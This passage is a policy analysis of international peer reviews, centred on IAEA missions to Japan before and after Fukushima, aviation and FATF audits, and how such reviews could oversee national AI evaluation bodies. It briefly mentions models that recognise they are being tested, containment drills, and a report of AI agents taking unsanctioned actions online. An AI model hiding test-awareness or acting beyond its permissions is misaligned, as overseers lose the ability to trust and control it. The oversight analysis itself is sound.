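A reform that follows a recommendation might have happened without it. At least ten of the 23 recommendations to Latvia concerned problems the country had already noted in its own preparatory documents. It had drafted the law on notifications in 2018, a year before the reviewers arrived. The reviewers also told the government to update its dose limit for the lens of the eye, but European Union law already required member states to lower that limit. In Spain, the follow-up team counted a national plan on radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in buildings, among the country's notable achievements, but EU law required such a plan too.

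Other changes are easier to credit to the review. The Latvian regulator added three consecutive sections to its manual that match three recommendations in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The follow-up team also recorded that the regulator wrote the first section in response to the corresponding recommendation.

The verdicts also suggest that the review made a difference. The team closed eight of the ten recommendations on problems Latvia already knew about, and nine of the 13 on problems the reviewers had added. Without the review, Latvia would probably have dealt mainly with the first group. The numbers are too small to measure the effect, and the EU or other IAEA missions may have pressed for some of the same changes.

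The self-assessment may account for part of a review's effect, because officials have to look for weaknesses before outsiders arrive. Comparing plans and results before and after the visit would miss this. A better test would compare countries that had a review with similar countries still waiting for one, though countries that volunteer may be keener on reform.

An AI secretariat could collect better evidence from the start. Before each visit, it would store a copy of the body's action plan with its deadlines. At the follow-up, reviewers would record whether each reform was already in that plan, whether the body completed it early, and whether a law or another review required it. The secretariat could then claim credit for a reform that nobody had planned before the reviewers proposed it, but not for one that a new law had made compulsory.

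### What an AI review could publish

A country that hosts an IRRS mission can keep the whole report restricted. An AI evaluation body has stronger reasons than a nuclear regulator to keep some of its work secret, but few of those reasons apply to findings about staffing or independence. The secretariat could therefore decide passage by passage what to withhold.

| Material | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
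| Findings, who should act, the host's reply and follow-up verdicts | Publish within 30 days of the final report |
| Evidence that reviewers asked for but did not receive, and who refused it | Publish, with the reason given |
| Security faults that an attacker could use | Publish once the body has fixed them, and summarise them without details until then |
| Private test questions, methods of defeating safeguards and details of unreleased models | Withhold |
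| Results of classified tests | Withhold, but publish how many files cleared reviewers read and how many met the criteria |
| Names of junior staff and what they told reviewers | Withhold permanently |

The host could ask the secretariat to remove a passage on one of these grounds, but not because it was embarrassing. The published report would mark each removal and give the ground for it. If a government still blocked the whole report, the secretariat would publish the date of the visit, the reviewers' names and the fact that the government had refused. Hosts would accept these terms before the review, because a government that has just read a critical report is unlikely to agree to them.

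The press release should include the finding that the team considers most serious, name the responsible organisation and use the report's wording. It should come out on the same day as the report. If journalists want news when the team leaves, a short notice that the visit has taken place would be enough.

### Follow-up within months

Two years would be too long to wait before checking an AI body, which might have replaced most of its tests by then. The IAEA allows that time so that hosts can make significant progress, and some reforms do need it. The interval could depend on who has to act:

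- Within a month, the body would show that it had corrected any serious fault in how it contains the models it tests, for example by repeating a failed drill on video.
- After six months, two reviewers would return for two days and check changes that the body can make alone, such as a rule on dated test plans.
- After 12 months, they would check changes that need money or recruitment.
- For changes that need a law, the government would publish a progress report every six months until the law was in force.

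A shorter interval would probably also get work done sooner, since organisations tend to finish things shortly before somebody comes to check. If two reviewers each spent two weeks on reading, the six-month visit and the report, five such visits a year would take 20 weeks of work, on top of the 90 weeks estimated earlier for the reviews.

The reviewers should look at evaluations that the body has completed since the first visit. Suppose the first team found that three of ten test plans were written after testing had begun. If the body has since finished eight evaluations, the reviewers can check all eight plans. If two of those were still late, adopting a new rule would not be enough to close the recommendation.

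Review teams could keep the confidence verdict but give it an expiry date. For example, a team might close a recommendation on confidence because the ministry had approved a second biologist's post and was about to interview candidates. If nobody had started in the post after four months, the secretariat would change the verdict to open and publish the change. It should also publish closure rates with and without confidence closures, so that readers don't have to count the verdicts.

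### When the standard changes between visits

The IAEA's rule would work for the part of an AI standard that covers independence, staffing and records, because governments would seldom change that part. It would work less well for a technical annex revised every year, because a body could follow last year's advice on test methods even after researchers had shown that those methods missed dangerous capabilities.

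Reviewers could keep the nuclear rule for the verdict and add a separate note on the current annex. Suppose the first team finds that a body never checks whether a model says it may be in a test. The body then starts searching its transcripts for such remarks. Before the follow-up, the network revises the annex to ask evaluators to use a new method that can also detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. The team would close the original finding and note that the body had not yet adopted the new method. The note would not count against the body's closure rate.

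If a revision shows that an old test gives false reassurance, the body should act before the follow-up. The network could mark such revisions as urgent. Each body would then have 30 days to list the conclusions that relied on the old test and tell the ministers who had received them. At the next visit, reviewers would check whether the list was complete.

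## Japan's reviews before and after the Fukushima accident

Japan hosted an IRRS mission in June 2007. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. No other country has had an accident on this scale since the IRRS began. Investigators blamed Japan's regulators as well as the plant's operator, so readers can check the 2007 review against what went wrong.

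### What the reviewers found in 2007

André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led a team of ten experts from nine countries, with support from IAEA staff. The team spent six days in Japan, about half as long as a full mission takes today, and reviewed only the regulation of nuclear power plants. Its report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), contains 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

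The regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and was attached to the ministry's energy agency. Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power, and IAEA standards required a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that did. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The team did not say whether NISA was independent of the ministry.

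The reviewers had recorded facts that cast doubt on NISA's independence. METI's minister signed reactor licences. Some of NISA's staff were career ministry officials who would later work in other METI departments, which gave them a reason not to upset the people promoting nuclear power. The team worried that frequent job rotation cost NISA expertise, but did not connect rotation with independence. Its main reassurance was a legal requirement that the minister put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted.

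The team was firmer about the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate body in the Cabinet Office. The NSC supervised NISA, double-checked its licensing reviews and wrote the guides that NISA used as licensing criteria. The reviewers found these responsibilities "intertwined". They recommended that Japan clarify the two bodies' roles and that NISA take the main responsibility for regulations and guides. They also noted that the bodies involved in licensing had never taken conflicting positions, and attributed this to consensus. It may also mean that the NSC's checks added very little.

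The team described a serious gap in Japan's regulation of severe accidents but responded mildly. Engineers design a reactor to withstand a defined set of accidents, called the design basis. Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond the design basis because, in the team's words, its plants were "considered to be adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures". NISA had pressed operators to prepare for such accidents anyway, but the preparations were voluntary. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. The team may have had no firmer requirement to cite, since none of the eight IAEA documents on its reference list dealt specifically with plant design.

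The team also found that the law allowed inspections only at certain times, and that any wider access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. It recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time. It found that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, and recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from them. The team also mentioned that operators had planned cover-ups of some past events.

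A minister who read only the executive summary would have missed most of this. Its three "major findings" were all favourable: Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, NISA played a major role in developing it, and work was under way to improve relations with industry. Its five priorities for improvement included the unclear roles of NISA and the NSC, but not inspectors' access, foreign experience or severe accidents. The summary also highlighted good practices, including NISA's programme for managing relationships and its thorough investigation of major events.

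### No follow-up before the accident

On 28 June 2007, four members of the IRRS team watched inspectors at work at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station. Eighteen days later, an earthquake shook the plant much harder than its designers had assumed. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) gives the acceleration in one direction at Unit 1 as 680 gal, compared with an assumed maximum of 273 gal. The reactors that were starting up or already running shut down safely. The IRRS team's report, issued that December, mentions neither this earthquake nor the risk of a tsunami.

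The earthquake showed that a natural hazard could exceed a Japanese plant's design assumptions by a factor of 2.5. NISA told operators to apply the lessons when re-evaluating their plants' earthquake resistance, and it accepted three five-day IAEA missions on the subject in 16 months. Reviewers on an IRRS follow-up could have asked whether operators were also re-examining other natural hazards.

The 2007 mission appears to have had no follow-up. When countries reviewed each other's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, they listed preparing for a follow-up among Japan's challenges. The government replied in September 2010, six months before the accident, that an advisory subcommittee had identified the issues and that NISA was responding to them. In that part of its summary, it named none of the ten recommendations and gave no date for a follow-up.

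The accident came three years and eight months after the mission, within the four-year interval the IAEA now recommends. Japan could therefore have kept to that interval without anyone from abroad checking its progress before the tsunami.

The 2010 report also shows that the government still relied on the assumption behind the missing rules on severe accidents. Many countries require operators to bring old plants closer to new standards, a practice called back-fitting. Japan had no general system for this, and the government explained that its plants already had sufficient safety margins. Japan's periodic safety reviews did not cover plant design.

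### What the investigations blamed

Government, parliamentary and private inquiries blamed complacency, poor crisis management, failure to keep up with international standards, and collusion between regulators and industry, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016).

The parliament's commission called the accident man-made in its July 2012 report. It concluded that the regulators were not independent of the operators or of the ministries promoting nuclear power, and that they lacked the expertise to supervise the operators. They had let operators decide whether to adopt important safety measures. The commission also found that the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

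In 2015, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano published the agency's report on the Fukushima accident. He wrote that a major factor was the widespread assumption that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. The IAEA's experts also found that several bodies shared responsibility for safety without clear lines of authority, and that a rigid inspection programme made it harder to find new problems. Japanese rules fell short of international practice on periodic safety reviews, the re-evaluation of hazards, severe accidents and safety culture.

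The table compares these conclusions with the 2007 team's findings. A recommendation counts as a strong statement and a suggestion as a weak one.

| What the investigations blamed | What the 2007 team wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority among several bodies | Recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the NSC | Seen, stated strongly |
| Rigid inspections | Recommended access for inspectors at any time | Seen, stated strongly |
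| Lack of expertise | Recommended better training and a workforce plan | Seen, stated strongly |
| Failure to keep up with practice abroad | Recommended making operators learn from foreign plants | Seen, stated strongly |
| Voluntary measures against severe accidents | Suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach | Seen, stated weakly |
| Inadequate reassessment of existing plants | Suggested more focused periodic reviews, with a summary sent to NISA | Seen, stated weakly |
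| Dependence on a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Found NISA effectively independent of the energy agency | Missed |
| Collusion with operators | Advised NISA to build trust with operators | Missed |
| Risk of a tsunami and a long loss of power | No finding | Missed |
| Poor crisis management | Did not review emergency preparedness | Outside the scope |

The team did best on matters it could establish from laws and interviews. But even if Japan had carried out all four recommendations in the table by March 2011, the tsunami could still have flooded the plant's emergency generators. The findings on severe accidents and periodic reviews were closer to the physical causes of the disaster, but the team stated them weakly.

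The review team and the parliamentary commission reached nearly opposite conclusions about NISA's relations with industry. The team had the impression that NISA directed and overruled operators instead of listening to them, while the commission found that operators had too much influence over the regulators. Both could be partly right, since a regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and still give way on expensive safety measures. The team would have needed to study some decisions about such measures to find out whether NISA did this.

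### The new regulator and its reviews

Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. Earlier that year, an IAEA team visited NISA to examine its stress tests, which assessed how plants would cope with extreme events. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*, the team advised that NISA should eventually require operators to have comprehensive programmes for managing accidents, a requirement that was missing in 2007 and still missing a year after the meltdowns.

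The NRA hosted its first IRRS mission in January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) lists a much wider scope than in 2007, including radiation sources, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness. Nuclear Engineering International reported that nineteen experts and five IAEA staff took part. The industry association JAIF counts 13 recommendations, 13 suggestions and two good practices. These totals are not comparable with those of 2007 because the 2016 mission had a wider scope and used newer standards.

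In its press release, the IAEA (2016) praised the NRA's independence and transparency and called for stronger technical competence as reactors prepared to restart. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, who had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission as an IAEA official, told reporters the team had also found that Japan's rules still did not let inspectors move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem.

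Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the inspection issue but Japan never took action, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). His criticism was slightly unfair, because NISA had introduced a new inspection system in January 2009 with closer scrutiny of how operators managed maintenance and quality. But the new system had still not solved the problem of access by 2016, nine years after foreign reviewers pointed it out.

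Training was another weakness. Japan had 150 inspectors, who took a two-week course, while the United States had about 1,000, who had two years of training, according to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*. The NRA's chairman accepted the criticism of inspections and staffing, and the NRA promised new laws and better training. Parliament amended the law in 2017 to allow a more flexible inspection programme with wider access.

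The follow-up took place on schedule in January 2020. The team of 18 found significant progress and stronger inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The new inspection programme did not come fully into force until that April, so the reviewers could examine the law, the preparations and the trials, but not how inspectors would use their powers against an operator who objected.

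The team recommended further measures on radiation protection for workers and on transport safety. Japan had asked for the review to cover the transport of nuclear material, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The transport recommendations therefore don't show that Japan had neglected advice from 2016.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) hosted its latest mission in early 2026, ten years after its first. In March, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the team had observed a highly independent regulator with clear leadership and a strong focus on safety, but mentioned the team's recommendations and suggestions only in general terms. The NRA published the final report in May, within a week of receiving it. Delegates who heard the statement had to wait two months to compare the praise with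 the final findings.

### Two readings of the 2007 review

Critics can say that the 2007 review failed because it was polite and had no force. Their best evidence is the finding on independence. The reviewers knew who signed the licences and where NISA's officials would go next, yet they asked only for clearer wording in the law. They also reserved their mildest criticism for the lack of rules on severe accidents, and such rules could have cost operators a lot of money.

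The reviewers also came from a small circle. Jukka Laaksonen of Finland, deputy leader of the 2007 mission to Japan, led the 2010 mission to the United States, with Kunihisa Soda as his deputy. In 2007 Soda had been a member of the NSC, one of the Japanese bodies under review, and an American regulator had been on the review team. People who expect to work together again may find it harder to write that a colleague's organisation lacks independence, though these overlaps do not prove that anyone was lenient.

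The IAEA also had no power to order a follow-up or penalise NISA for the delay. A body with powers over the host might have set a deadline for new rules on severe accidents, but it would first have had to decide that they were necessary.

Defenders of the method can reply that the reviewers found real defects and the government didn't fix them. The clearest example is inspections. The 2007 team stated the problem plainly, cited the standard and said what should change, but in 2016 another team found that inspectors still didn't have free access. Japan was also willing to host IAEA teams after the 2007 earthquake, so it could probably have arranged an IRRS follow-up if it had wanted one.

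The later missions support this reply. An IRRS team had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2007, but parliament changed the law within about a year of the 2016 mission. The method was much the same, and the host was more willing to act. However, Japan had been through a nuclear disaster by then, and the NRA needed public trust before reactors could restart. A government that has had no such shock may respond to a review as Japan did in 2007.

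The two explanations fit different findings. The government bears most of the blame for the inspections, because the reviewers told it exactly what was wrong. The reviewers bear more of the blame for the finding on independence, since ministers could reasonably take it as approval of the existing arrangement. Both are at fault on severe accidents, because the team understated the problem but still described the legal gap in a report that any official could read.

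One case cannot show whether a harsher report would have prevented the accident. NISA might have rejected it, or accepted it and still been writing new rules in March 2011. The case also cannot show how often peer reviews miss serious faults. Other countries with equally weak regulators may have received equally mild reports but had no tsunami to expose the faults, and nobody will know if a review prevents an accident elsewhere.

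Hindsight also makes it easy to match findings to causes. The team made 28 recommendations and suggestions, so a few of them would fit almost any accident. If an ageing pipe had burst at a 25-year-old plant, people would now cite the team's suggestion to extend systematic ageing reviews to younger plants.

### Warning signs in a review of an AI evaluation body

Readers of an AI review could check it for several features of the 2007 report before any accident happens. One is a finding of independence based on laws and organisation charts. A chart would not show, for example, the informal reports to a White House office that former American officials described to the Associated Press. Reviewers should also ask where the body's staff come from, where they expect to work next, and what happened the last time a test result embarrassed the ministry or a developer.

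Reviewers should be suspicious when a host doesn't check something because it assumes that thing is safe. For example, an evaluation body might decline to test a model with its safeguards off because the developer's safeguards have worked so far. Similar reasoning left Japan without rules on severe accidents. The review report should say what would happen if the safeguards failed, and who has examined that possibility.

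Reviewers should take similar care with voluntary measures. NISA could cite operators who had prepared for severe accidents at its request, much as an AI body can cite developers who give it early access. Reviewers should ask the body for a case in which a developer refused an expensive request. If the body then dropped the request, the arrangement depends on the developer's goodwill, and reviewers should state this in the summary of their report.

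A record of complete agreement is another sign. Suppose a second team checks every evaluation before it goes to ministers and has approved all 40 so far. The evaluations may all have been good, or the checkers may be reading them too quickly. Reviewers could insert a serious error into an old file, such as a conclusion based on the wrong version of the model, and give it to the second team to see whether anyone notices.

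Readers can test the report's summary by picking the five findings that seem most serious and counting how many it includes. They should also compare the host's public statements with the full list of findings. Quoting only the praise is weak evidence of a problem, because governments with good regulators do it too, as Japan's 2026 statement suggests. It matters more when the host has also delayed publishing the report or cannot say what it has done about each recommendation.

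A missing follow-up date is easier to judge. A reader should be able to find the date, the name of the person responsible for each reform and the evidence the next team will want to see. If a later team finds the same fault, it should send the recommendation to someone with more authority than the body that failed to act on it. For Japanese inspectors, that meant parliament, because NISA could not change the law that limited their access.

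## Voluntary review compared with compulsory review

In 2007 foreign reviewers told Japan that its inspectors needed free access to nuclear plants, and in 2016 another team had to repeat the advice. The IAEA could not force Japan to follow it. In aviation and finance, governments have to accept similar reviews, the organisation in charge publishes the results, and a bad result can cost a country money. An AI review could apply some of the same pressure, but it has had mixed results in both fields.

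### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how governments oversee the safety of airlines, airports and air traffic control. According to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, ICAO launched the audits in 1999 because of concerns that some states could not oversee safety. Its assembly made the audits mandatory for all members. By January 2025 the programme had reached 187 states, or 97% of the membership by ICAO's count.

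ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors work through standard questions, each tied to one of eight "critical elements" such as legislation, qualified staff and the resolution of safety problems. If a state can't produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it "not satisfactory". The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies, so 480 out of 700 gives about 69%. Because every question counts equally, a missing paragraph in a manual can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines.

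Anyone can look up a country's scores on ICAO's website. In 2008, each state still decided whether to post its full report or a one-page chart, although other governments could read the full report in confidence, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). States now sign a memorandum accepting that ICAO will publish their results and mark serious problems with a red flag.

ICAO gives a state a red flag when the state lets an airline or another licence holder operate below the minimum requirements, at immediate risk to international aviation. Thailand received one in 2015. GantNews reported that ICAO had warned the country in March and given it 90 days to respond. Specialists from the British aviation authority's consultancy began helping the Thai regulator in April 2016, and ICAO later removed the flag, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

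ICAO cannot ground an airline, and other governments decide whether to act. The American aviation regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country does not meet ICAO standards. ICAO audited that regulator too, and The Air Current reported from an internal meeting that the audit found no significant safety concern. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, was free to put off its next review for years.

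States can still delay compulsory audits. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and related activities between 2022 and 2024 and postponed ten more at states' request. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists seven postponements and 20 completed activities for 2025.

ICAO publishes nothing about individual states from its separate audits of aviation security. Other member governments see two charts showing how far a state meets the standards, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. An AI review could similarly publish its findings on staffing but restrict access to those that would help an attacker.

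### Evaluations of financial controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, directly or through regional bodies, and all of them undergo evaluation. No treaty requires them to, but most take part because staying out would worry foreign banks.

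A team of officials from other countries rates the host on whether its laws and institutions comply with 40 recommendations and, separately, on whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as depriving criminals of their profits. A country can do well on compliance but badly on outcomes. IRRS reviewers look at both rules and practice but don't rate them separately, so readers have to work out any gap between the two from the text.

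Member governments meet to discuss the disputed ratings and adopt the report, and the FATF then publishes it in full. A country with poor ratings usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agree an action plan with deadlines. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or restrictions to them. Banks and investors read both lists and may take their business elsewhere.

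### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety have a legal duty to submit national reports on the safety of their nuclear installations, including how they regulate them, and to discuss the reports with each other. Each party answers written questions about its report and presents it to a group of other parties in Vienna, but the process includes no site visits.

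Many of the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not complete every step of the latest review on time. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the April 2026 meeting records that 13 parties filed no report, 11 filed late, 11 did not attend, and another eight attended without presenting a report. None of the 13 that filed nothing has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less for reactor safety, but China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, filed late.

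The parties that took part submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to 96% of them on time. The groups identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 22 good practices. However, the parties noticed that methods and outcomes differed between groups, despite the checklists they had introduced to prevent this.

Each country under review belongs to the group that reviews it, and the group agrees its conclusions by consensus. Only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's website at the time of the meeting, though some parties had published theirs on national websites. The IAEA posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the party objects, a rule much like the one for IRRS reports. A country with a poor review faces no penalty, and its next review meeting is in April 2029.

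Before the Fukushima accident, the other parties used this process to raise Japan's IRRS follow-up, but Japan's duty to report did not require it to act.

| | IRRS | ICAO audits | FATF evaluations | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody, apart from a ten-year duty in the EU | All ICAO members | All jurisdictions in the FATF and its regional bodies | All parties |
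| What reviewers measure | Regulation, against IAEA standards | Share of standard questions satisfied | Compliance of laws, and results in practice | The country's own report |
| What is public | The report, unless the host objects | Scores and red flags | The full report and the lists | National reports, unless a party objects, and a summary of the meeting |
| What follows a bad result | A follow-up, if the host requests one | Other states may restrict flights | Banks and investors may pull back | The country reports again at the next meeting |

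### Whether pressure improves compliance

The broadest evidence comes from research on treaties. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve the less effective treaties.

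This evidence offers limited support for compulsory AI reviews. Trade treaties may work because governments want the trade, so their success doesn't show that a threat to trade would make a safety treaty work. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from the intentions its signatories already had.

The FATF's lists are a closer comparison. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others, and that the effect was stronger where a country depended on foreign capital. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions under its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. There is no comparison group for that rise, and many of the same countries still had trouble getting results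 from their laws.

The lists appear to work by deterring investors. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper covering 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some investors may already have been leaving because of the problems that led to the listing, although Kida and Paetzold tried to account for this.

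Weak aviation oversight has improved slowly even under compulsory audits. According to ICAO, the global average score was 67.71% at the end of 2024, after a quarter of a century of audits. Aviación al Día reports that it rose to 69.8% in 2025. The weakest of the eight elements audited was the resolution of safety problems, at 57.14%. ICAO also recorded 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985, which suggests that auditors can find faults much faster than governments correct them.

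None of these studies isolates the effect of a duty to accept review, because in finance that duty comes with publicity and penalties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closest example of a duty without them, and about a quarter of its parties filed their 2026 reports late or not at all. Making an AI review compulsory would therefore probably achieve little unless the result had consequences.

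### What the pressure costs

A government that needs a better score has a reason to fix the easiest problems first. An ICAO score is based on 700 questions, so answering seven more satisfactorily raises it by one percentage point, whether they concern paperwork or unsafe aircraft. ICAO is aware of this risk, and to prepare for new questions on safety management it trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a process has a real effect or exists only on paper. The FATF added its separate ratings for practical outcomes for much the same reason.

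Governments also bargain over results that can hurt them. The FATF's members are states with rivals and allies, and they make the final decisions on ratings and lists. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan had by then completed 26 of the 27 steps in its original action plan. Jaishankar may have exaggerated his government's influence, and the FATF had technical reasons for keeping Pakistan on the list, since the missing step concerned prosecuting the leaders of terrorist groups. But a minister whose country was under review would find it hard to believe that politics had played no part.

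Compulsory review is often hardest on poorer countries. They have fewer officials to prepare for an evaluation, and a bank can stop serving a small market at little cost. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally face listing only if they posed a significant risk, and would have longer to improve first. In 2026 ICAO set up a study group that will consider, among other things, how to make audits more useful to small states. ICAO can also arrange practical help. After a 2016 audit, for example, it arranged for experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help Kyrgyzstan.

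An AI scheme with penalties would have the same problem. An institute with five staff would fail more criteria than the British one, even if few developers released dangerous models in its country. Its government might then close it rather than pay for improvements.

Penalties would also make hosts less frank, and reviewers of AI testers depend heavily on frankness. The UK's AI Security Institute published an account of its own agents' unsanctioned actions on the internet. If the institute could have lost the right to test models because of a finding on containment, its managers would have had a strong reason to publish less.

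### Partial compulsion in the European Union

EU law makes some kinds of peer review compulsory. The nuclear safety directive requires each member state to assess its own system and invite an international peer review at least once every ten years. The review need only cover "relevant segments" of the system, and the state must report the outcome to the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to invite a review, but a bad review is not in itself a breach. The directive doesn't require a follow-up mission, so Spain could wait more than six years for one without breaking the ten-year rule.

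Regulation 2019/1020 covers market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. Under Article 12, peer reviews are available to authorities "wishing to participate". A network of national authorities and the Commission draws up the method and timetable and receives the results. The regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

This provision covers national authorities that enforce the AI Act, because Article 74 of the act applies the regulation to AI systems. Any of them could already volunteer for a review. The provision probably does not cover the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models, which rests on separate parts of the act. There appears to be no public report of a peer review of any authority's AI work. Reviewers would not yet have much enforcement to examine, since the EU has postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems by 16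 months.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of essential services, has a more detailed procedure, which is also voluntary. Experts from at least two other member states can examine an authority's powers, funding, staff and effectiveness, and the host may object to an expert only if it gives reasons. The experts attach the host's comments to their report instead of rewriting it, and the host decides whether to publish. Countries designing an AI review could adopt most of these rules, but someone other than the host should decide on publication.

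The EU does make peer review compulsory in some other areas. National accreditation bodies, which confirm that laboratories are competent, must undergo peer evaluation under Regulation 765/2008. If a body passes, authorities throughout the EU must accept certificates from the laboratories it has accredited. The authorities that supervise cybersecurity certificates must also undergo peer review at least every five years. In both cases, countries rely on each other's certificates and have a clear interest in their quality. A market surveillance authority's mistakes can also affect neighbouring countries, but those countries don't have to adopt its conclusions.

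### Three proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for compulsory review. It proposes an international organisation, modelled on ICAO and the FATF, that would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would check that a country had adopted agreed rules on civilian AI and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. A country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate, so enforcement would continue unless governments acted to stop it.

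Reviews of national bodies would be central to this scheme, because a certificate based only on legislation would be worth little. Reviewers would have to follow case files, watch inspections and test whether a regulator could stop a dangerous release. Unlike IRRS teams, they would also have to reach an overall verdict, and ministers would fight hard over it.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the leading powers have different interests, that some states may use monitoring to learn a rival's secrets, and that the departure of one large market could make others leave. Their plan would start with a small group of countries and leave contact with companies to national regulators, so that the international organisation saw fewer secrets. The organisation would monitor companies itself in countries that cannot afford a regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart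 and colleagues, 2023) adds that, for any such body, standards may not keep up with the technology and countries may see no reason to join.

The plan also did not foresee American policy in 2026. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a certified country would require a licence to develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a threshold they expected to change over time. The American executive order of June 2026 sets up only voluntary access to models before release and disclaims compulsory licensing. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, would therefore fail the first assessment unless it changed its policy or the standard became much weaker. Other governments are unlikely to ban imports of American AI to make the United States comply.

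An "IAEA for AI" would go further and send international inspectors to developers. *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, proposed such a body, with authority to inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use. Reviews of national testers could help its inspectors decide where to focus. Nuclear safeguards already combine national and international work, with states keeping their own accounts of nuclear material and IAEA inspectors checking them. Critics can answer that a country hiding a dangerous project would show peer reviewers an excellent testing institute, so inspectors could never rely on a favorable review.

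Cooperation between AI institutes requires the least from governments. The institutes already write guidance and run joint tests, and peer review would show them how far to trust each other's results. The main objection is that institutes without legal powers would be certifying one another's competence while others made the important decisions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists generally agreed that evaluation needs independent organisations as well as the institutes.

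### What governments would accept in late 2026

The United States favours voluntary arrangements at home. It sent a working-level delegation to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, where its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. A compulsory international review would conflict with that position, but a voluntary review of the American testing centre would not. The White House might still object to foreigners asking about its informal contacts with the centre's staff.

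China is building its own institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in July, but none was Western and few were African, and some participants in the specialists' meeting thought it offered few clear commitments. A Chinese government research academy has also called on organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. China hosted a full IRRS mission in 2025 with Americans on the team, so it does not reject foreign peer reviewers in principle. But it does not belong to the network of AI institutes and is unlikely to accept a standard it had no part in writing.

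The European Union has the most experience of peer review and the strongest powers over AI developers. In Geneva it called for a credible, independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. A compulsory review of national authorities would need new legislation, and the EU has just delayed part of its AI law. The AI Office could volunteer for a review without waiting for new legislation.

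The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs issued their summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between rich and poor countries, protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four includes a review of national testing bodies.

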